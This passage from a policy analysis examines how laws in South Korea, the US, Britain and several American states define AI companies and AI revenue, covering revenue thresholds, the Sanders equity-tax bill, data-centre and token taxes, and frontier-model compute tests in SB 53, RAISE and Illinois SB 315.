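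The rules are clearer about total revenue than about AI revenue. Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree would count the 1 trillion won on a headquarters basis, which presumably means the foreign company's own sales and not those of a Korean branch. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim describes the AI revenue test as the previous year's sales in the "AI service" part of the business. It is unclear from that wording how much of the revenue from an office software subscription that includes an AI assistant would count.

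Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic each take in far more than $662 million a year, so they meet the total revenue test and nobody has to work out their AI revenue. The AI revenue test makes a difference only for smaller companies, and it is easy to apply to those that sell nothing but AI. It would be harder to apply to a company such as a foreign maker of accounting software with $300 million in sales and a few AI features. If those features accounted for just 2.2 per cent of its sales, the company would need a representative.

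Critics disagree about whether the Act demands too little of companies or too much. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the thresholds exempt all but the largest technology companies. That is hard to reconcile with the AI revenue threshold, because many fairly small software companies sell more than $6.6 million of AI services a year. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that the Act as a whole is too blunt, because its broad definitions cover ordinary tools and it imposes heavy reporting duties instead of performance-based oversight.

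South Korea's experience may not show much about whether companies would try to avoid a threshold, because they have little to gain by avoiding this one. The representative answers the government's inquiries and deals with safety reports, and the fine for failing to appoint one is at most 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). No large company would reorganise to avoid that, but one might if the same threshold decided whether it owed several billion dollars in tax.

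### The American 50 per cent test

The US Treasury's rules on outbound investment contain a share test, though it does not quite measure AI revenue. The rules restrict American investment in certain work on AI, semiconductors and quantum technology in "countries of concern", in practice mainly China. President Biden issued the underlying order in August 2023, and the rules took effect on 2 January 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Americans must report some deals with a "covered foreign person" and may not make others.

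A Chinese company is a covered foreign person if it engages in any of the listed activities. The 50 per cent test extends the term to other companies that depend financially on such a company. The text of the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires some tie between the two, such as a board seat, an equity interest or a contractual power to direct management. The company with that tie is then covered if:

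(revenue from such Chinese companies) ÷ (total revenue) > 50%

Covington's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule to Implement Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024) explains that a company is also covered if more than half of its net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses is attributable to Chinese companies that the rule covers. The rule adds up the contributions of several Chinese companies, leaving out any that contribute less than $50,000. An investment firm in Singapore that took 20 per cent of its revenue from each of three Chinese AI developers would reach 60 per cent and be covered.

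Counting whole companies avoids the allocation problem. If a Chinese subsidiary earned a tenth of its revenue from AI and the rest from telephones, all the revenue its parent drew from it would count, and nobody would have to separate the two. The drawback is some over-inclusion. A parent could also try to get below 50 per cent by moving the telephone contracts to a different subsidiary, but it would have to move enough income and spending to get below that level on all four measures.

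A domestic law could use the same idea. If all of AWS counted as AI, a 50 per cent test based on revenue would exclude Amazon, while one based on operating profit would include it. Spending may be an even better measure for young AI businesses, which often spend heavily for years before they earn much.

Congress has since decided to replace the 50 per cent financial test with a 50 per cent ownership rule, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The change is in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the yearly defence bill. The new rule covers a company because of who owns it, whereas the old test could cover a parent because of what its subsidiary earned. The Act also covers companies under the "direction or control" of certain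 Chinese persons and leaves the Treasury to define those words, according to Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026).

Skadden's lawyers are unsure whether the change will make much practical difference. The Treasury has until about March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the existing ones apply until it does, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. The change will remove the clearest American example of a share test connected with AI, though it doesn't show that the financial test failed.

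### How the British government divides AI revenue

The British government has estimated the AI revenue of diversified companies for statistics, not to enforce a law. It commissions a yearly study of the country's AI industry (UK government, *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, 2022 to 2025). The edition covering 2024, *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), divides AI companies into two kinds. A "dedicated" company's main source of revenue is its own AI product, service, platform or hardware. A "diversified" company offers AI products or services as part of a broader business. The study excludes companies that only use AI made by others, although the researchers say the line between using AI and building a product on someone else's AI has become hard to draw.

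The researchers count all of a dedicated company's revenue as AI revenue. For a diversified company, they estimate from web data how many of its employees work on AI and attribute revenue to AI on that basis. In its simplest form the calculation is:

AI revenue = total revenue × (AI employees ÷ all employees)

If a company had £1 billion in revenue and a tenth of its staff worked on AI, its AI revenue would be £100 million. The estimates for the whole country were:

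| Year | Dedicated companies | Diversified companies | Diversified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £5.2 billion | £5.4 billion | 51% |
| 2023 | £4.5 billion | £9.7 billion | 68% |
| 2024 | £4.9 billion | £19.0 billion | 79% |

Dedicated companies were still the majority in 2024, at 56 per cent of the 5,862 AI companies the researchers found. But 296 of the 320 large companies were diversified, and large companies accounted for 85 per cent of AI revenue. If these estimates are right, a law that covered only companies earning most of their revenue from AI would have missed nearly four-fifths of Britain's AI revenue.

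The study's AI revenue figures may well be too high for diversified companies. Dividing them by the study's employment figures gives about £340,000 for each AI worker at a diversified company, against £160,000 at a dedicated one. AI workers at large companies may really bring in twice as much, but the method would produce a gap like this anyway, because it credits each AI worker with roughly the average revenue per employee of the whole company. For an engineer at a profitable software company, that includes revenue from products unrelated to AI. The method can also underestimate AI revenue, since a data centre full of AI chips may earn a great deal with very few staff.

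The researchers accept that the increase "inevitably includes" products that companies used to call software or data analytics and now call AI. They tightened their inclusion criteria because so many company websites had begun to mention AI. Even so, 165 large companies entered the study in 2024, partly because they now described their products differently.

The study also treats Google DeepMind as a dedicated AI company, although its parent, Alphabet, is not one. This is reasonable in a survey of British businesses, but a law that did the same would count Alphabet's AI research arm as an AI company and not the parent that controls it. If DeepMind earned its revenue by charging other parts of Alphabet, Alphabet could also affect DeepMind's size under a revenue test by setting the prices.

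### How companies could respond to a revenue test

The British companies had little to gain from relabelling except publicity. If a tax applied to products labelled AI, companies would have a reason to do the opposite and call an AI assistant a "productivity feature" or an AI model "analytics software". Microsoft redrew its business lines in September 2026, which suggests that this kind of relabelling would take little effort.

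A company could also reduce its AI revenue, under a rule that counted only separate sales, by bundling AI with other products. If it stopped charging $40 for an AI assistant and instead included it with office software at a higher price, customers might pay much the same as before, but none of that money would count as AI revenue. Specialist developers could do little of this, because they have no other products to bundle with their AI.

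A group whose model subsidiary was close to an AI revenue threshold could also keep it below the threshold by lowering the fees it charged sister companies. Testing the group as a whole would prevent this, but if the test used AI's share of revenue, a company could more easily avoid it by merging with a larger business, as in the worked example. xAI's sale to SpaceX in February 2026 reduced its AI share in this way, whatever the reasons for the sale.

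A merger can reduce AI revenue in dollars. OpenAI supplied $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter of 2026. If Microsoft bought all of OpenAI, those payments would become internal transfers and drop out of Microsoft's consolidated revenue. Microsoft would add OpenAI's sales to outside customers, so its total might still rise, but by less than the amount of those sales.

The best reply to these objections is that accountants and tax officials routinely divide joint income. Under American and international accounting standards, a company that sells several distinct products in one contract must divide the price among them, normally in proportion to what each would sell for alone. Most countries' tax laws require companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would. Many American states tax a share of a national company's profits, using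 a formula based on its sales there. None of these methods produces a "true" figure, but governments still use them to collect a great deal of money.

This reply works well for bundles. The accounting rule would assign $30 of the $90 package to the assistant, and auditors already check such calculations. It works less well when AI is too integrated into a product for accountants to treat it as distinct, or when nobody sells anything similar separately. Tax officials could compare fees between subsidiaries with some market prices, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others sell access to their models to outside customers. They would find it harder to price the exclusive right to use an unreleased model, which no outsider has bought.

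These methods offer little guidance for advertising, where there is a single payment for a single product, or for AI used internally, where there is no payment. A legislature could still impose a formula, as the American states do, and require every company to split its revenue in proportion to cost or headcount. This would stop companies from picking the rule that suited them, but it would give them a reason to change whatever the formula counted, perhaps by giving AI engineers a different job title.

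How accurate the AI revenue figure must be depends on how a law uses it. If a safety law applied to every company with more than $1 billion in AI revenue, Microsoft would be covered whether its figure was $37 billion or three times that. If the law taxed AI revenue at 5 per cent, Microsoft would save $50 million for every $1 billion it relabelled as non-AI revenue. A test based on AI's share of total revenue has a further weakness. Even if everyone agreed on a company's AI revenue, the company could lower its AI share by buying an unrelated business, such as a supermarket chain.

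## Taxing AI companies and forcing them to separate their AI business

A tax based on AI revenue gives companies a reason to combine AI with the other things they sell. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would force large companies with both AI and other businesses to put the AI business into a separate company. The federal government would then take half of that company's shares.

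Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it had no cosponsors at the time. It was still in committee in August and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Which companies would owe the tax

The tax applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from an "applicable AI trade or business". Under the U.S. Senate text, this means a business engaged in "activities related to" at least one of four things:

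- AI data centres, which are sites that develop or run AI models "at scale". The term also covers any site with more than 20 megawatts of power that can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cool its equipment with liquid.
- AI computing infrastructure, which means chips, and products containing chips, that "will be used" in an AI data centre or to train or run AI models at scale.
- AI services, which means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Treasury would adjust this figure every year.
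- Advanced robotics, which means researching or making machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial work with some independence.

The bill defines neither artificial intelligence nor "at scale". Its second test for a data centre doesn't mention AI, so a large, liquid-cooled supercomputer that only forecasts the weather would count as an AI data centre.

The words "activities related to" could extend the tax much further. A power company that sells electricity to AI data centres is arguably engaged in an activity related to them. Its sales to ordinary homes might also count towards the $200 million test, which covers receipts from the whole trade or business. A court could well read the words more narrowly because the heading of the tax refers to "systemically important AI companies", although the definition's only measure of importance is the $200 million.

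Because the bill classifies whole businesses, accountants would have to decide where one business ends and the next begins, rather than how much of an $80 subscription is AI revenue. American tax law has no single definition of a trade or business. If all of Microsoft is one business engaged in activities related to AI, it has nothing to separate and the government gets half of the entire company. If only part of Microsoft is such a business, the company has to split in two and the government gets half of the AI part.

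### Paying in shares

A company would pay the tax by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50 per cent. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and hand them over. Its existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the government an equal number.

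Under the Sanders bill, companies would pay the tax in shares, not cash, and gross receipts would only determine which companies owe it. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* misreads the bill when it objects that a levy on gross receipts would take money that unprofitable developers need for research. A developer might still find it harder to raise money, since new investors would know that the government would receive a share for every share they bought.

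A growing start-up near the threshold would also have a strong reason to turn customers away, because a company with $199 million in AI receipts owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes half its shares.

### The separation rule

The bill's structural separation rule has five parts. The first bars an AI company from conducting any other business, so one split off from Microsoft could not sell Xbox consoles. The second bars it from owning shares in, lending to or otherwise financing any business other than "the applicable AI trade or business". It's unclear whether this lets an AI company invest in another AI company. If it does, Amazon could move its stake in Anthropic into its separated AI company. If not, Amazon would have to sell the stake or find another owner that the bill allows.

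The third part is probably the hardest to apply. It bars any entity engaged in any other business from holding the AI company. This would stop Amazon from keeping its AI business as a subsidiary, which is presumably the aim. But the word used is "held", with no requirement of control and no minimum stake. In a normal spin-off, a parent gives its shareholders shares in the new company. The shareholders of a large American company include pension funds, banks and insurers, many of which are engaged in some other business. Read literally, the rule would prevent those shareholders from owning even one share of the AI company.

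The fourth part bans the AI company from sharing an officer or director with any entity that is not an applicable AI company. This would stop it from sharing management with its former parent, but "entity" also seems to cover a university or hospital where a director is a trustee. Reason (2026) describes the bill as a ban on sharing personnel, which is too broad because ordinary engineers could still work for both companies. The fifth part bans joint ventures with outsiders but leaves ordinary contracts legal, so a separated Google search company could keep buying Gemini's answers.

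The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would have to make existing companies separate their AI businesses within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Companies that met the definition later would have 90 days from the date they met it. By comparison, General Electric took more than two years to split itself into three companies after announcing its plan in 2021.

After a company separates its AI business, only the new AI company owes the tax. At SpaceX, for example, the government would get half of the AI business and no share of the rocket business.

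The bill is less clear about a company that misses the deadline. One clause postpones the tax until separation is complete, while the next imposes it on the "separated entity" no later than the deadline. If the company hasn't separated, no such entity exists. The separation section also sets no fine for being late.

### Applying the bill to the four companies

Nvidia is the easiest of the four to classify, since the data-centre products that dominate its sales are mostly AI computing infrastructure. Its gaming chips are harder to classify because the definition depends on how a buyer "will" use a chip, and a games studio might buy graphics cards for drawing and later run AI models on them. If gaming chips fall outside the definition, Nvidia would have to spin off a gaming company that depends on the same chip designs and software as its AI chips. Whether or not gaming chips count, the government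 would get half of nearly all of Nvidia's business.

At Amazon, the AI company would include the Trainium chips, the Nova models and the data centres where Anthropic trains Claude. It would probably also include much of AWS. The bill defines an AI data centre as all the buildings and equipment on one site or on connected sites, so a single hall of AI chips could bring in neighbouring halls that host websites.

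To separate from Amazon's AI business, the retail business would have to give up its robotics unit, because the warehouse robots it develops count as advanced robotics. It would then have to buy robots from that unit. It would also lose the profits of AWS, which made more than half of Amazon's operating profit in 2025.

Reselling Claude and other models through Bedrock may or may not count as "distribution". Making models available for a fee is distribution in the everyday sense. But in American copyright law the word usually means handing over copies, and Bedrock's customers receive only the models' answers. Amazon would gain little from the narrower meaning, because the AI data centres that run Bedrock would bring the company under the bill anyway. The meaning matters more for a software company that has no data centres and builds another developer's model into its product.

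Microsoft could become that kind of company. Suppose it put Azure and its MAI models into an AI company and kept Microsoft 365, its office software, in the old one. To keep offering the Copilot assistant, the old company would buy AI from the new one and pass it on to its customers. If that counts as distribution, the old company would be engaged in an AI business too. Copilot for business has 20 million paid seats, so even at a dollar a month each it would bring in over $200 million a year. The old Microsoft would then have another 90 days to separate. It could avoid a second separation only by dropping Copilot or letting customers buy it directly from the AI company.

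Google has the same difficulty with Search, where Gemini writes many of the answers. The government could treat Search as a customer of the Gemini business and leave it outside the AI company, or treat it as a distributor of Gemini and include it, along with all of its advertising. There is no obvious way to choose, and the choice affects the largest part of Alphabet's revenue.

The table assumes a fairly narrow reading of "activities related to". On the broadest reading, almost nothing would be left in the last column.

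| Company | Very likely in the AI company | Unclear | Probably stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data-centre chips and networking | Chips for games and design | Very little |
| Amazon | AI data centres, Trainium, Nova, Bedrock, robot development | Other AWS services, Alexa, the Rufus shopping assistant | Shops and deliveries |
| Microsoft | AI data centres, Foundry, MAI models, Maia chips | Other Azure services, Microsoft 365, Bing, LinkedIn | Xbox consoles |
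| Google | AI data centres, DeepMind, AI chips, sales of Gemini, Waymo | Search, YouTube, Gmail, Android | Phone and device hardware |

### The bill's defences and gaps

To stop a company from avoiding the tax by dividing its AI business among ten subsidiaries with receipts of $150 million each, Sanders's bill adds up the receipts of related companies. It uses an existing tax rule that generally links companies through ownership of more than 50 per cent. Microsoft's minority stake in OpenAI would therefore not cause the two companies' receipts to be combined.

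The bill combines receipts but taxes each company separately, so the government could end up with more than half of a subsidiary. If an AI company owns a subsidiary that also does AI work, each owes half its shares. The government gets 50 per cent of the subsidiary directly and half of the parent, which owns the other 50 per cent. The government's total interest in the subsidiary is then 50 + 25 = 75 per cent. A company could avoid this by merging its subsidiaries before the tax took effect.

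Large buyers would have to tell the tax authorities what they spent on AI and who sold it to them, which would make it harder for sellers to hide receipts. The U.S. Senate's official summary of the bill gives the reporting threshold as $25 million a year, but the bill's text ties it to a figure elsewhere in the tax code that rises with inflation and now exceeds $30 million. Buyers could easily report purchases of AI chips but would have more trouble with office software, because they may not know which model the software uses or how much computing went into training that model. When a company uses its own AI internally, there is no buyer to report it.

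The bill would also make it harder for AI companies to escape it by moving abroad. When a foreign company takes over an American one, current law generally treats the foreign company as American for tax purposes if the American company's former shareholders end up owning at least 80 per cent of it. For AI companies, the bill would lower this threshold to more than 50 per cent. It would also treat the foreign company as American if its managers mostly run the group from the United States and the group has at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there. Both rules would exempt a group with substantial business in its new home country.

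It is unclear whether the tax also applies to companies that have always been foreign. The basic definition covers "any corporation", which would include TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The drafters probably didn't mean to include such companies, since the rules on moving abroad would then have little purpose.

A company that underpaid would face a rate of 60 per cent. If it had 100 existing shares, it would owe 150 new ones instead of 100, because 150 is 60 per cent of the resulting 250. If it had issued only 80, the penalty would be 150 − 80 = 70 shares. The text is unclear on whether those 70 include the 20 it still owed from the original 100, so the government could end up with either 60 or 63 per cent.

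The penalty for filing no return is weaker. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a flat $1 million replaces the usual charges. Existing law generally applies accuracy penalties, including the type that would carry the 60 per cent rate, only when a taxpayer has filed a return. A company worth hundreds of billions could therefore file nothing, argue in court that it isn't an AI company, and might risk only $1 million beyond the shares it owed anyway.

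A bigger gap is that the bill doesn't regulate the prices a separated AI company charges its former parent. Suppose Google's search company could pay its AI company either $1 billion or $10 billion a year for Gemini. At first, Google's old shareholders would own all of the search company but only half of the AI company. The higher price would move an extra $9 billion a year into the company they half own, costing them $4.5 billion a year. They would prefer the lower price, and Google could set that price in a 20-year contract before the government owned any shares.

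Google could also load the AI company with debt, so that more of its earnings went to lenders and less to shareholders, including the government. The Treasury could try to block such arrangements through its general power to make regulations, but the text contains no specific rule against them.

### The case for public ownership

Sanders defends the bill by pointing out that AI models learn from books, journalism, computer code and conversations that hundreds of millions of people produced, mostly without payment. He therefore regards AI as a public resource, like Alaska's oil, which has funded yearly payments to the state's residents for decades. The official summary also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves proposed public funds with stakes in AI.

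Shares would give the public, through the government, a vote in company decisions, which an ordinary tax could not. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says a commission would use the government's votes to block decisions that harm Americans. Shares can also be valuable while a company such as Anthropic is losing money and would owe little or no tax on profits.

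Sanders expects the fund to start at $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. If $7 trillion is half the value of the AI companies, they must be worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could hardly be worth that much together, so the estimate almost certainly includes a large part of the integrated platforms. The size of the payment therefore depends on the same unclear definition of an AI company as the tax does.

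Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agrees with Sanders that the concentration of power is the most urgent risk from AI but rejects his remedy and reaches a very different conclusion about what to do. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government cannot be neutral when it regulates, buys from and investigates companies it partly owns. He adds that Alaska and Norway built their sovereign wealth funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

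The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, worries that government directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. These objections would apply even if everyone agreed on which companies were AI companies.

### Whether anyone can fence off AI

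Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* objects most directly to the separation rule, arguing that a large technology company may be unable to tell its AI business from its other businesses. It compares separating them to dividing companies into online and offline in 1998, shortly before the distinction blurred. R Street, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that AI is now part of almost all these companies' services.

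The objection is persuasive for Search and office software but much less so for data centres and chips. Amazon can list the data centres that hold AI chips, and another company could own them. A narrower bill that separated only data centres and chip-making would be fairly easy to apply, but the government would have no stake in many of the products people use.

Governments had this argument about the internet a decade earlier. In 2015 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, studied how to tax digital companies that made large profits in countries where they had few staff or offices. It concluded that it would be "difficult, if not impossible, to ring-fence the digital economy" for tax purposes, because the digital economy was becoming the economy itself. It did not recommend a special tax, but left countries free to introduce one if they respected their treaties.

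Several countries have taxed digital services. France introduced a 3 per cent tax in 2019, and Britain followed with a 2 per cent tax in 2020. Neither tax defines a digital company. The British tax applies to revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. A group pays only if these services bring in more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. The tax therefore covers Amazon's revenue from its marketplace but not from the goods it sells itself.

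The British tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 90% of it from five groups, according to the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. So a tax on listed services can work even if nobody can separate the whole digital economy from the rest. But Google and Amazon passed much of the British charge on to advertisers and sellers, and the American government objected that such taxes singled out American companies. Canada abandoned its own tax in June 2025, under pressure from President Trump, a day before the first payments were due.

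An AI tax could copy this method by listing the services it covers, such as paid chatbots and access to models. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a digital services tax among its options for American lawmakers. If that tax covered search engines, Google would owe the same amount whether or not Gemini wrote the answers. This would avoid the hardest question in Sanders's bill, but only because the tax would no longer be specific to AI.

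### Taxing data centres

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to tax data centres. In August 2026 the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* set out a low single-digit percentage tax on the gross receipts of data centres in the United States. Whoever operates the centre and can sell its services would pay. The tax would exempt small company IT departments, unless the company sells AI, cloud computing or something similar. It would also exempt small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies.

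A receipts tax doesn't work well when a company uses its own data centre. If Google runs Search on its own machines, no customer pays for the computing, so there are no separate receipts to tax. Wyden's staff would solve this by setting a minimum taxable amount. It would equal the yearly cost of running the centre, including part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, plus a profit margin. The operator would pay tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater.

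The proposal does not specify the margin or the exact tax rate, but suppose the margin is 20 per cent, the rate is 2 per cent, and a centre costs $5 billion a year. Its minimum receipts would be $6 billion, and the tax would be $120 million. Google would owe that much even if it used the whole centre for Search. If it rented the centre out for $8 billion, it would owe $160 million.

The minimum could apply to operators with more than $25 billion in data-centre assets, and to any centre that does more than half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. The staff would also look at financing and guarantees, so a company could not avoid the minimum merely by having someone else own the building.

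Microsoft, Google and Amazon would all pay a lot under this plan, and nobody would have to decide which of their products were AI. Anthropic would owe less tax itself because it rents most of its computing, although its suppliers would probably pass on some of the cost. Nvidia would pay little because it mainly sells chips to the operators, so the plan is a poor way to tax the profits of the AI boom. It would also tax the storage of bank records and films, which has little to do with AI. These effects matter less if the aim is to make data centres pay for the strain they put on power and water supplies, which is one of Wyden's reasons for the tax.

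Companies might respond by building abroad. Wyden's staff proposed taxing data centres in space but left foreign data centres that serve American customers for further study. Wyden announced his next proposals on 23 October, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). One of them still combined an excise tax on data centres with the loss of certain tax breaks, according to *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026).

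An electricity tax would be even simpler, because meters already measure electricity use. In August, Representative Andrea Salinas introduced H.R. 10102, which would charge data centres with over one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year.

### Taxing tokens

Another group of proposals would tax how much work AI models do. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers already count them to bill customers. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, would tax tokens at a rate linked to unemployment and spend the money on creating jobs. Leddy reported in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Casar introduced it on 6 August 2026. The bill too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

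A token tax could cover Gemini inside Search, because the model produces tokens even when the user pays nothing. It would also treat Microsoft and a specialist developer alike if their models produced the same number of tokens. But it would miss Nvidia's chip sales, and probably much of the AI that ranks advertisements and guides robots, because that AI doesn't work by generating text.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, doubts that anyone can define a token well enough to tax it. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026), he asks how to identify one token when software can divide and rearrange data in endless ways. Developers choose how their models split text, so the same sentence can be ten tokens for one model and thirteen for another. A tax per token would reward developers for using longer tokens. A law could count characters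 instead, but it would need further rules for images, sound and the hidden text that some models write while working out an answer.

The rate would also have to be set carefully. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data, without giving a figure. If the unit were a token, even a hundredth of a cent would come to $100 per million tokens, ten times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5's output when it launched the model in 2025. A flat rate would also add a much larger percentage to the price of small, cheap models than to that of expensive ones, although the expensive ones are more likely to replace skilled workers.

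### Taxing profits, capital gains and spending instead

Many tax specialists think AI needs no separate tax. Holtz-Eakin argues that governments can still tax income and consumption, however companies generate them. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours simple and neutral taxes, would rather tax the profits from AI than remove tax breaks from data centres. Sean Bray, also of the Tax Foundation, suggests that countries with a value-added tax, a tax on consumption, extend it to digital services it doesn't yet cover. The United States has no such tax, and Bloomberg Government expects that introducing one would be unpopular.

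Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect an AI-specific tax to slow the use of AI without raising enough to repair public finances. They would reform capital taxes more broadly, because the gains from AI are likely to go mostly to owners, whose income the government already taxes more lightly than wages. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, also wants to tax some of this wealth as it grows or when heirs receive it.

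None of these taxes depends on whether Microsoft is an AI company. Microsoft pays on its profits from both Xbox and Copilot, so it gains nothing by calling Copilot something else. Unlike a corporate income tax, a capital gains tax can also collect money from the founders and investors of a developer that has never made a profit.

Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, replies that the corporate income tax already fails to tax large multinationals properly, and suggests that AI companies pay in stock instead, as Sanders's bill requires. Multinationals can move profits between countries, but better rules on profits would also apply to drug makers and banks, and none of them would have to prove that they weren't AI companies.

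## Defining a company by the frontier models it trains

Unlike a tax on profits, a safety law has to define which companies are AI companies, because very few businesses could build a model capable of causing a catastrophe. California, New York and Illinois have all adopted the same definition, which is based on both the size of the models a company has trained and its revenue.

### The two tests in SB 53

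California's SB 53 classifies a company as a "frontier developer" when it trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The text that AGORA reproduces also counts computing that the developer "intends to use", so the law covers the company from the first day of a training run planned to exceed that threshold.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data), reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving more of the training to the later stages.

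A frontier model must also be a foundation model, trained on broad data and suited to many uses. A company could train a very large model on only driving footage or protein sequences without being covered by the law. Waymo's driving software and Nvidia's biology models are therefore unlikely to count as frontier models, however much computing they use.

A frontier developer becomes a "large" one if its group also passes the $500 million revenue test. The duties differ a good deal:

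| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
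| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for breaking these safety rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row makes the revenue test more important than it looks. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it, although an employee it punished for speaking up could sue. The penalty also hardly matters to the largest companies, such as Alphabet, which took in about $1 million a minute in mid-2026.

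### How three states arrived at the same formula

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The final text of SB 1047 set minimum compute and cost thresholds for covered models. It also covered any model that a company made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* connects the revival to the California report on frontier AI, which had emphasised transparency and reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models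 down completely, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information, so its crude definition does less harm.

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, originally had a more elaborate definition. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, as well as models "distilled" from these using more than $5 million of computing. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. The new model can acquire much of the older one's ability at a small fraction of the cost.

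The original Act counted a company as a "large developer" if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments also removed the $100 million cost floor for models and the rule on distillation.

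Removing the cost floor probably made the law more durable. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, they cost $139 million, which is above the old floor. If newer chips halved the cost of each operation, the same run would cost about $70 million. The amended Act would still cover the resulting model, but the original Act would not, even though the model would be just as capable.

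Removing the spending test had the opposite effect on some companies. A start-up that had spent $400 million on training and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the original Act, but it is an ordinary frontier developer under the amended one and is exempt from most of the duties.

Illinois adopted the formula in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as modelled largely on the other two, with an added requirement that large frontier developers pay for an independent audit every year. In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains" a frontier model, while California's definition uses "has trained". A company that had stopped training large models might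 therefore argue that the Illinois definition no longer covered it, but it would permanently remain a frontier developer in California.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means practically every major developer in the world. A developer therefore can't avoid the laws by moving to another state or country.

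### What New York asks about ownership

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must be registered with the state to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The form covers ownership as well as names, addresses and contacts. The statute, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a developer that is privately held, or has a privately held parent, to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it has to list only owners of 50 per cent or more. Developers must renew the registration every two years, or sooner if the ownership of a frontier model changes.

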